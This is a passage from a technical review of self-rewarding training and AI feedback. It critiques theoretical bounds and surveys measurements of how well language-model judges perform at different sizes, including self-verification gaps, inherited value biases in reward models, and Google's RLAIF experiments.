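Fine-tuning on the selected responses preserved part of the gain. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose relative to greedy decoding from the original model by 19 percent for Phi-3.5-mini and by about 9 percent for Mistral-7B, though with a wide margin of error for Mistral-7B. On the easier GSM8k problems, Phi-3.5-mini gained under 2 percent. These figures are probably somewhat high, since they come from the best checkpoint of each run and from combinations that had already looked promising.

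### Repeating the rounds

Sharpening in this form uses a frozen judge. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead update the judge each round. The reward in round *t* is $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, the log-probability under the current model, and the KL penalty measures distance from that same model. They track the policy condition number $\kappa_t$, the current model's coverage coefficient.

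Their negative result concerns a single round. For some problems, whatever the algorithm, the updated model gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of samples in the round. A model that spreads its probability thinly has a large κ₀, and if κ₀ is comparable to *n*, the failure rate doesn't become small. Thin spreading is easy to come by in long texts. If the top token at each step along the favourite response has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

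The positive result is that repetition shrinks κ. In the proof, its distance from a fixed point *U* falls by a constant factor in every round:

$$\kappa_T \le U + q^T(\kappa_0 - U), \qquad q \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

Here *c* is the lowest probability that any of the models gives its favourite response on any prompt. After *T* rounds, the share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of at most 1 − δ is, up to logarithmic factors, no more than

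$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2},$$

with γ for the smallest log-probability gap between a favourite and its runner-up. The term $B_T$ vanishes exponentially with the number of rounds. What remains falls as 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many samples per round. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor start.

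The bound doesn't support this conclusion as it stands. The definition of *c* includes the starting model, so 1/*c* is at least as large as κ₀, which is an average of the same inverse probabilities. The permanent term in the bound, $1/\sqrt{c}$, is therefore at least as large as $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, the term that vanishes with more rounds, so any number of rounds improves the bound by at most a factor of two. For the same reason, the paper's formula for how many rounds it takes to remove the influence of the start, $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$, gives zero or a negative number. Measuring *c* only after the first few rounds might rescue the claim, but that would require a proof that the model becomes confident by then.

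For the question of where training ends, a simpler calculation is more informative. If every round reaches its exact optimum, each one raises the current probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β, and after *T* rounds

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{(1+1/\beta)^T}.$$

Three rounds with β = 1 thus give the eighth power, the same as one round with β = 1/7. The table above therefore also describes repeated training, with κ falling from 2.5 to 2.2, 1.7 and 1.4 in successive rounds. Repetition speeds up convergence but never changes the order of the answers, so the model converges to A whether or not A is right.

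The theorem's "optimal response" is the model's own most likely response, whether or not it is correct, and the error rate of order 1/√*n* is the rate at which the model fails to be confident. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They describe a later stage of efficient learning, but the theorem includes no external preference for the model to learn in that stage either. With finite samples, a round can accidentally change which response is most likely, but the argument gives no reason to expect such changes to make correct responses more likely.

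A prompted judge, by contrast, may give its highest score to a response other than the model's favourite. Suppose it scores B one point above the favourite, A. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of B against A by *e*, about 2.7, so B overtakes A in the first round. A frozen prompted judge therefore moves the policy towards the response with the highest score, which may be better or worse than the favourite. Self-rewarding in practice usually means prompting the model to grade, so the theorem explains less of its success than the paper's title suggests.

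### The solver-verifier gap

Neither theory predicts how quality will change over a real training run. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to predict this in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, using a pair of differential equations that they borrow by analogy from physics and fit to data.

In the experiments, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt and scores each one. A program discards the low-scoring responses and keeps the remaining one with the lowest uncertainty, measured as negative log-probability per unit of length. The model is then fine-tuned on that response, and the next epoch uses the updated model. The reward therefore combines the score the model gives when prompted with the log-probability it assigns to the response.

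Let $U_s$ be the average uncertainty of ordinary responses (the solver) and $U_v$ that of the selected ones (the verifier), so lower values count as better. The gap is $G = U_s - U_v$. The model assumes that both uncertainties fall at rates proportional to how far the gap is from some final value $G_\infty$:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -a_s k\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -a_v k\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad a_s > a_v \ge 0.$$

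Subtracting one equation from the other gives an exponential curve for the gap, and from it a limit for the solver:

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-k(a_s-a_v)t}, \qquad U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{a_s}{a_s-a_v}\,(G_0 - G_\infty).$$

Suppose the solver starts at 60 and the verifier at 40, where lower is better, the final gap is 5, and the solver improves three times as fast as the verifier. The solver then ends at 60 − 1.5 × 15 = 37.5 and the verifier at 32.5. If the verifier had not improved, the solver would have stopped at 45. In this model, a solver can do better than its verifier's initial selections only because the verifier's selections also improve.

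Over ten epochs, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training problems rose from 30 to 45 percent on MATH and from 73 to 89 percent on GSM8k. Exponential curves explained more than 90 percent of the variation in its uncertainty on both datasets. But a curve whose starting height, speed and end point are all free will fit most quantities that fall and level off. The constants come from the run itself, so the fits describe training after the fact. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from the first few epochs to predict the rest, which would be a harder and more useful test.

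A bigger problem is that training minimises uncertainty directly, so a fall in uncertainty is nearly guaranteed and is weak evidence of better quality. For most combinations of model and task, accuracy did rise as uncertainty fell, with correlations usually stronger than −0.85, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation was slightly positive, about 0.17. Under one scoring method, accuracy and uncertainty both fell after several epochs. Sun and colleagues suspect that the program was selecting wrong answers in which the model was confident, which is what sharpening does when the model favours a wrong answer.

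They also measured pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of *K* responses is right. Training raised it for small *K* and slightly lowered it for large *K*. The model gave some right answers more often and stopped giving others, which leaves later rounds less to select from. The equations can represent gains that level off, but they don't explain why the measured gains level off as early as the second or third round.

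### Arguments that a closed loop cannot improve

Some authors argue on general grounds that a model cannot keep improving from its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a proof for the barest case. If a successor *R* learns only to imitate samples from its predecessor *Q*, its expected loss is

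$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R),$$

where the entropy *H*(*Q*) is fixed. The minimum is at *R* = *Q*, so perfect imitation changes nothing.

With finitely many samples, imitation does change the model, but only at random. Suppose each new model copies the answer frequencies in *N* samples from the previous one, and diversity is the probability that two random answers differ. Each generation then loses a fraction 1/*N* of its diversity on average. For *N* = 100, diversity halves in about 69 generations. Eventually only one answer remains. In the three-answer example, it is A with a probability of 40 percent, B with 35 percent and C with 25 percent, so expected accuracy does not change, whereas sharpening always picks A.

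Both results assume that nothing selects among the samples. A judge does select among them, even if it only reads off log-probabilities, so the proof doesn't apply to RLAIF. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that any other objective becomes part of the system and needs its own analysis. They argue, but don't prove, that when one model supplies the proposals, the targets and the verdicts, a rising score may only mean that the model agrees with itself more. The work on sharpening formalizes this concern for one reward.

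They also calculate how much outside correction a loop needs. Let each update mix in a share $\alpha_t$ of a fixed external distribution *P*:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)Q_t.$$

Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − $\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the outside share. The initial error disappears in the long run if these shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, so the outside share doesn't have to stay above a fixed minimum. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains permanently.

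Zenil and colleagues are also careful about the data-processing inequality. Their example is a list of *n* positions with a single 1. With eight positions, the list contains 3 bits about where the 1 is, but someone who may inspect only four learns 2 bits on average. Inspecting more positions yields more usable information from the same list. The inequality limits what any amount of computation can extract. A real model may extract much less than that limit, so the search that sharpening performs could still help it.

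### Model size, starting quality and outside information

None of these limits includes a parameter count. The closest term is log|Π|, the complexity of the class of models, which increases the number of samples that larger models require. In the version of the repeated-rounds theorem for linear models, the bound grows roughly as $d^{3/2}$ with the number of features *d*. Fu and colleagues show that this dependence disappears when a few directions contain most of the variation in the features, and they suggest that larger models learn such representations. Even if they do, this would only reduce the number of samples a model needs to become confident.

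Size can matter indirectly if a larger model's favourite response is right more often or its verdicts are more accurate, as in Young's conjecture about ρ. Whether this happens has to be measured, because the theories take the ranking of responses as given. Sun and colleagues provide limited evidence that factors other than size also matter. They compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model with the same architecture but at different stages of training. The fitted solver rate $a_s$ was 146 for the version with the least prior training and 16 for the one that had already been through reinforcement learning. The difference therefore came from how much improvement was still available after the earlier training.

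Starting quality therefore sets the limit in a closed loop, but it includes both coverage and ranking, and a model can be good at one without the other. Coverage determines how quickly the model reaches the end point, and ranking determines whether that end point is any good. If the model ranks a wrong answer highest, better coverage only gets it to that answer sooner.

Once the model's own scores get the ranking wrong, only outside information can systematically correct it. Zenil and colleagues point out that this information can come from a proof checker, a program's test suite or the rules of chess rather than from people, even when the model generates all the training examples itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked sources of feedback from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself. It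 found that the improvements researchers had demonstrated followed this order. This observation agrees with the theory, though the literature is very young, with 74 percent of the papers dating from 2026.

The outside source must also be better than what the loop already produces. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected responses with responses from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that scored 60 percent on MATH and 91 percent on GSM8k. On MATH, where pure self-training had brought Llama-3.2-3B to 49 percent, the replacements added 3.4 points on average. Their timing (early, late or evenly spread) made a difference of about two points. On GSM8k, where self-training had already reached 89 percent, the replacements lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

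## Measurements of how judging ability changes with model size

In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran an early test of whether larger models judge better, to find out whether AI feedback was worth trying. The test used 438 conversations, each ending in two responses, one more helpful, honest or harmless than the other. Models already picked the better response in well over 90 percent of the 221 conversations that came from earlier work, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, a response that is both harmless and useful should beat one that dodges the question.

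Bai and colleagues compared two kinds of judge. One was a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human preferences, which had to give the better response the higher score. The other was a language model that answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better. The language models became more accurate as they grew, up to the largest, with 52 billion parameters. Reasoning step by step before answering helped the larger models considerably, and averaging the probabilities from five such chains of reasoning helped a little more. Bai and colleagues forecast from these trends that models above 52 billion parameters would compete with reward models trained on human feedback.

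The forecast covered only this test, which has just 438 comparisons. At 85 percent accuracy, the standard error is 1.7 points, so small differences between neighbouring model sizes may be due to chance. The test also doesn't measure how well a model compares two of its own responses, which may differ less than pairs written to have a clear winner.

### Judge benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

On larger and more varied collections, agreement is well below 90 percent. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters on 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets. The reference labels record human preferences, AI preferences or a benchmark's own criteria, depending on the dataset. On a held-out quarter of the pairs, the judges agreed with the labels 66.5 percent of the time on average. The first column of figures below shows agreement for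 three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba.

| Judge | Unmodified | With refitted priorities | Fine-tuned on all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 74.3% | 75.7% |

Agreement with the reference labels rises by about 2.5 points with each doubling in model size, both from 4B to 9B and from 9B to 27B. Under the Gaussian assumptions behind Young's theorem, these levels of agreement correspond to effective correlations with true quality of 0.42 for the 4B judge, 0.50 for the 9B judge and 0.61 for the 27B judge. Choosing between two responses from the same policy with the 27B judge would then improve true quality by about 45 percent more than choosing with the 4B judge. This estimate is rough because mistakes in the reference labels lower every judge's agreement.

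An effective correlation depends on both what a judge can tell about a response and what it looks for. Cao and colleagues tried to separate the two. They had each judge compare two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual correctness, one at a time. They then fitted a weight for each attribute so that the weighted comparisons predicted the reference labels. This changed the judge's priorities but not its attribute judgments or the model itself. With refitted priorities, the 4B judge comes within 1.3 points of the unmodified 27B judge. Refitting both judges narrows the gap between them from 7.0 points to 4.8, and fine-tuning on roughly 37,500 labelled pairs narrows it to 2.7. So a good part of the larger model's advantage seems to come from default priorities that are closer to those behind the labels.

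Each dataset has its own weights, so some of the improvement comes from peculiarities of the datasets. In RM-Bench, for example, differences in style make the labels easy to predict. Without RM-Bench, the average improvement across all judges falls from 5.5 points to 4.0.

When judges chose different winners, they still agreed on harmfulness in 91.5 percent of comparisons, but on the correctness of the final answer in only 66.0 percent and on factual accuracy in 64.2 percent. This fits Young's conjecture that pretraining strongly encodes common moral distinctions, though judges can agree and still be wrong.

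Other recent tests mostly show accuracy rising with size within a model family. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found steady increases on four benchmarks, both for judges that write out a verdict and for judges trained to give a score. Google's PaLM 2 judges show a similar pattern, which the next section covers.

The smallest models are often useless as judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Kev, a family of small models trained to make decisions. The 0.8-billion-parameter version performed near chance. Going from 4 to 9 billion parameters added 0 to 3 points, depending on how the question was asked. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is objectively correct, Kev-9B was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for Anthropic's Haiku. Training improved Kev's scores greatly on some benchmarks, but the models had much of the ability beforehand.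 When the task was to choose the best of four responses, Qwen3.5-4B without this training did at least as well as Kev-4B.

Small models also use instructions poorly. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), several models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones, agreed closely with people on basic quality and security tasks. Adding guidance to the prompt, such as examples of how to judge, helped most models with 14 billion parameters or more, but most smaller models could not use it. A constitution is a similar kind of guidance, so promptability, which Young treats as separate from knowledge, probably rises with size as well.

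Judging ability follows size much less closely when the models come from different families. *FairJudge* (2026) trained judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that did well across three benchmarks, whereas Qwen2.5-72B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 were not consistently strong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks, and some models' rankings changed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. A claim that one model judges better than another therefore means little without the name of the benchmark.

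Greater accuracy does not always bring greater consistency. On JudgeBench, the Kev judges reversed 38 to 39 percent of their verdicts when the responses swapped places, and the larger judges did no better. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the judge's prompt and found no consistent gain in stability from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B. The comparison is incomplete, because its smaller models were more often too erratic to measure, even when the wording stayed the same. However, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* found that planted biases misled larger judges less often, at least among judges that write out a verdict. In training, sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with than sensitivity to order. Averaging over both orders cancels much of the order effect, but two versions of the same principle may train the policy differently.

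### Questions the judge cannot answer

Larger models are probably more accurate judges partly because they can answer more of the questions themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench, and had to correct 15 of the reference answers, which GPT-4 had written. Six models answered every question, and experts graded all 1,200 responses. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered the same question correctly.

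The study measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a subset of questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges without a reference answer reached a κ of 0.56 when they had also answered correctly and 0.22 when they had not.

GPT-4o had trouble grading responses to questions it had got wrong mainly because it lacked the right answer. On pairs of responses to these questions, its κ was 0.86 with an expert's reference answer and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. Ignoring ties, that is roughly the difference between 93 and 58 percent agreement. Some questions may be hard both to answer and to grade, but the improvement with an expert's answer makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. A later section discusses reference answers as a remedy.

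A model's answering ability is a better guide to how well it judges than its parameter count. On the finance questions, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was right 51.9 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B was right 46.3 percent of the time.

This pattern is a problem for a model that judges itself, because its verdicts are least reliable on the questions where it most needs to improve. But each model answered each question only once, so the questions it "could not answer" include some that it would get right on another attempt. Those are the questions where selecting among several answers could help.

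*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* studies methods that use a few correct labels to remove the bias from many model verdicts. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no such method can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. This limit therefore applies when researchers use a model's own verdicts to measure whether it has improved.

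### Models judging their own answers

Song and colleagues directly measured how much a model could gain by judging its own answers, as a generation-verification gap. Benchmark accuracy doesn't show this, because most benchmarks use responses from other models. They tested base models, which are pretrained but not tuned further, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 72 billion parameters.

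Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The same model then judged the answers in one of three ways:

- In multiple choice, the score is the probability the model gives to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect" as the next word.
- In chain-of-thought verification, the model writes a short justification and then gives a score from 1 to 10 or a simple verdict of correct or incorrect.
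- In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners go through to the next round.

A program kept the answers that passed, and the gap was the resulting change in accuracy. No training took place at this stage.

Song and colleagues describe the gap as zero or negative for the smallest models under nearly all methods, but their figures are less clear-cut. Qwen-1.5 0.5B fits the description, with a gap of −0.01 points when it scored answers from 1 to 10. Qwen-2 0.5B had a gap of 0.64 points with scores, but 3.39 points when the answers with the highest multiple-choice probabilities were selected. For Llama-2 7B, the gaps in the same two settings were 0.25 and 2.20 points. It is safer to conclude that the smallest models gained almost nothing from verdicts that required written reasoning.

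For larger models, the result depends on whether one takes the absolute gap or the relative gap, which is an average over questions:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\text{accuracy after filtering} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}\right].$$

The Qwen-1.5 family has the most complete results, covering seven sizes. The table shows its results on GSM8K after removing answers that scored below 8 out of 10. The last column gives the gap under multiple choice for comparison.

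| Parameters | Accuracy before | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Gap with multiple choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% | −1.4 |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 2.7 |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 4.6 |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 7.4 |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% | −5.6 |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% | −2.0 |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 4.8 |

The relative gap rises with model size, except for a dip at 7B. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of computation used to train the base model. The slope differs between model families. The absolute gap shows no such trend and hardly changes from 4B upwards. Under multiple choice, it is unpredictable whether a model's verdicts will improve or worsen the selected answers, and the 14B model's verdicts made them worse.

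The relative gap can rise without any improvement in judging. A judge might keep 90 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If half of a model's answers to a question are right, filtering raises accuracy from 50 to 60 percent, a gap of 10 points and a relative gap of 20 percent. If three quarters are right, filtering raises accuracy from 75 to about 82 percent, so the absolute gap falls to about 7 points while the relative gap rises to 27 percent. Part of the trend in the table could arise in this way. The increase from 4B to 72B is larger than in this example, which suggests that judging did improve, but the table doesn't show how much of the increase came from better judging.

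Song and colleagues separated the effects of generator size and judge size by crossing generators with judges in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap rose with the size of the judge when the generator was fixed, but fell as the generator grew when the judge was fixed, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. When a model judges itself, both effects apply as it grows, which could explain why its absolute gap stays flat. Using a small model to judge a large one would save computation, but the gap wasn't always positive.

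This comparison is the study's best evidence that larger models judge better, because it tests the judges on the same answers. It also favours pairing a large judge with a small policy over self-judging at any size. The gap between judges alone doesn't show whether the resulting training is worth the cost of a large judge.

The results for base models may not carry over to the models people usually train with RLAIF. Song and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with versions tuned for chat or instructions. Neither Qwen-1.5-Chat nor Qwen-2.5-Instruct showed the trend in the relative gap. Llama-2-Chat did, but across only three sizes. It is hard to interpret why some tuned models lack the trend, because tuning can add abilities that have little to do with pretraining compute, and some recent models already went through a round of self-improvement during tuning.

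### Trivia, sudoku and the factual gap

Self-judging rests on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Trivia may be an exception, since a model that never learned a fact can neither state nor check it. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Qwen-2's accuracy rose from 6.5 percent at 0.5B to 41.5 percent at 72B, but its gap never reached 1 point. The other families did no better, and many of their gaps were negative. Larger models were more accurate on these questions but no better able to improve by checking their own answers.

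Sudoku solutions should be easier to check than to find, because solving puzzles of arbitrary size is NP-hard, while checking a completed grid is quick. The test used 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 percent of them and had a gap of 17.0 points, so the answers it selected were right about three times as often as its answers overall. The three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps within 0.1 points of zero. The check is simple, but a model must still go through four rows, four columns and four blocks without error.

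Size alone did not produce the gain, however. Llama-3.1 70B had a gap of 5.5 points, while Llama-3 70B had a gap of −0.8. Song and colleagues think that pretraining exposes most models to examples of checking mathematics but not sudoku, and that smaller models lack the reasoning ability to make up for the missing examples. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they cannot yet predict which tasks a given model could improve on.

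The trivia result appears to conflict with a more recent study. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models learn to check facts before they learn to state them. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned four families of open models on ten paraphrases of each. Every family came in two sizes, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the model could state each fact, confirm it and reject a false version. For part of the training, the models could check facts well but hardly state them. The larger models usually closed this gap sooner, and the smaller Phi-4 model never closed it.

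The ability to check facts also survived later training better than the ability to state them. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the first set collapsed, but the ability to check it declined slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in the larger models. After training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and old answers when checking. The training data contained nothing to indicate that the old answer was now wrong. A judge that behaved this way would reward outdated answers along with current ones.

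Similar patterns appeared in much larger models. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models for stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both state and check well-documented facts, and could do neither for obscure ones. For facts between these extremes, there was a gap between the two abilities. The gap was wider in small models distilled from larger ones, which were also better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones. Giving the models more time to reason did not close the gap.

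For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted the right score in 80 percent of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88 percent. If half of its answers to each question were right and it judged them at these rates, filtering out the answers it rejected would leave 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of every 100. Accuracy would rise from 50 to 87 percent, a gap of 37 points. Song and colleagues found gaps below 1 point on trivia.

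Differences between the models and the facts could explain some of this, but so could two of the assumptions. First, the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model may find its own wrong answers much more convincing. Second, a model can average 50 percent by always getting the same half of the games right and the other half wrong, in which case selecting among its answers to any one game would not help. Davidson and colleagues did not test selection among a model's own answers. Their finding that checking is the more durable ability therefore explains how a model could have knowledge it fails to use, but gives little reason to expect that self-judging would recover it.

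### Repeated rounds and combined verdicts

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers they had selected, then repeated the process with the updated models. On GSM8K, where the models reasoned before judging each answer correct or incorrect, the gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank at a similar rate in the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B models, and reinforcement learning gave similar results to fine-tuning. On MATH, the gap took about four rounds to get that small. The larger models started and ended with higher accuracy, but they did not improve for more rounds than the smaller ones.

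The diversity of useful answers fell as the gap shrank. Pass@K rose for small *K* and fell for large *K*, as in Sun and colleagues' runs. A model can judge one of its own rare correct answers to be wrong, and training then makes that answer even rarer.

A further experiment suggested that the judge's errors probably caused the loss of diversity. Diversity did not fall when an answer key selected the 7B model's answers. It fell again when Qwen-1.5 72B selected them, because on some questions even the larger model accepted wrong answers, and training concentrated on those. A better judge can therefore delay the loss of diversity, but in this experiment a judge ten times larger did not prevent it.

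The form of the verdict also mattered. With multiple choice, the 7B model's gap disappeared after one round. Multiple choice changed accuracy on individual questions drastically, sometimes for the worse, whereas reasoned verdicts improved accuracy slightly on most questions. A method that produces a large gain in the first round may therefore produce no further gain in the second.

Asking a large model to judge the same answer repeatedly probably wouldn't improve its accuracy much. Song and colleagues sampled 64 verdicts on each of a set of answers and found that the larger models' verdicts hardly varied for most answers. These models' mistakes are mostly systematic, so averaging won't remove them. Combining different methods of judging is more promising, because their scores correlated only weakly with one another.

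Combining methods did help in most cases. Song and colleagues kept an answer only if it passed every filter, with these results for Qwen-2 on GSM8K:

| Model | Multiple choice | Reasoned verdict | Reasoned score | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.5B | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 7B | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 72B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

For the three larger models, combining all three filters worked better than using any single one. The 0.5B model gained nothing from the combination because its reasoned judgments added almost no information. Adding filters also did not make up for a bad one. Qwen-1.5 14B had a gap of about −6 points with multiple choice alone, and the gap was still −5.6 after both kinds of reasoned judgment were added. Combining filters makes better use of a model's existing ability to judge its answers, so it may increase the gain from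 a round of training. However, the study did not train on the combined verdicts, so it does not show whether they would delay saturation.

### Values inherited from the base model

The measurements so far score judges by how often they agree with a label or an answer key. Judges can also differ in what they value, and there is no obvious reason for those differences to disappear as models get larger. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma to find out what reward models keep from the language models they usually start as.

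Researchers had reward models score single words as answers to 54 versions of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models based on Gemma did. The Gemma models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. One developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preferences. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love".

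The language models that the reward models were built on already differed in this way. Small Llama and Gemma models showed the same preferences in the probabilities they gave to these words, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on each base with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both the others after 100,000 pairs.

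The experiments that varied the amount of data used only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, so they don't show directly what scale would do. For evidence on size, Christian and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. They treated the difference between two models as an implicit reward. If Gemma gives a word probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the score is

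$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings. The distance between them grew with model size for Gemma and, with one exception, for Llama.

The score may grow with model size because the difference in values grows, or because larger models put more probability on their most likely word. It weights each word by its average probability, so it can grow even when the ratio between the two models' probabilities stays the same. If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 50 percent and Llama gives it 10 percent, the score is −0.48. With probabilities of 90 and 18 percent, it is −0.87. The measurements are therefore good evidence that the difference persists up to 70 billion parameters, and weaker evidence that it grows with model size.

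Larger models also have no right answer to converge on. Greater size could give a model a more accurate representation of both freedom and love, raising Young's ρ for each, without determining how much weight each deserves. The priorities that Cao and colleagues fitted to their judges differed even between models of similar size. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B, from the previous generation, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Those differences must come from something other than parameter count, presumably the training data and the tuning.

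In RLAIF, the base model can affect the outcome through both the labels and the reward model trained on them. More labels can correct a preference the reward model inherited only if the judge does not share it. When a model judges itself, the policy, the judge and often the reward model all come from the same pretraining, so even several hundred thousand labels may not correct a preference they share. A larger judge from the same family could have the same problem. A judge from another family would have different preferences, but they might be no better.

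## Training experiments with larger, equal and identical judges

Within a model family, larger models usually judge more accurately. Testing whether they also train better policies requires training runs, and Lee and colleagues at Google carried out an early set in 2023. Their judges differed greatly in accuracy, but the policies trained on the judges' labels hardly differed. Although the models are long out of date, this result still needs explaining.

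### A much better judge and a slightly better policy

The policy was always PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS), the smallest of the three PaLM 2 models that served as judges. For the summarisation baseline, the researchers fine-tuned XS on Reddit posts paired with human-written summaries. Training then followed the standard pipeline, with an XS-sized reward model. Human raters ranked the resulting summaries against the baseline's.

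Judge agreement rose steeply with size, from 62.7 percent for XS to 73.8 percent for Small and 78.0 percent for Large. Only the XS and Large judges went on to train a policy:

| Source of the reward | Win rate against the baseline | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Labels from the Large judge | 71% | 59% |
| Labels from the XS judge | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scores from the XS judge | 74% | 65% |

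The gap between 71 and 68 percent could be chance (p = 0.07), and it vanishes in the last column, which corrects for summary length. Training made the summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to 164 with the Large judge's labels, and raters tend to like longer summaries. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. They call the method imperfect, but it applies equally to both judges.

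AI labels also did about as well as human ones. Raters were evenly split between the policy trained on the Large judge's labels and the one trained on human labels for summaries, and nearly so (52 percent) for helpful dialogue. The AI-trained policy did better on harmlessness, with 88 percent of its responses harmless, compared with 76 percent for human feedback and 64 percent for the baseline. Combining AI and human labels gave no improvement over human labels alone. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback helped meaningfully after the researchers corrected for length.

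Lee and colleagues never changed the size of the policy, and they trained with judges of different sizes on only one task. Their only evidence that larger judges train better policies is therefore the difference between 71 and 68 percent on that task. The steep rise from 62.7 to 78.0 percent, which Young cites, is in judge agreement.

### Why the difference in accuracy hardly shows

Under the Gaussian assumptions of Young's theorem, agreement converts to a correlation with true quality:

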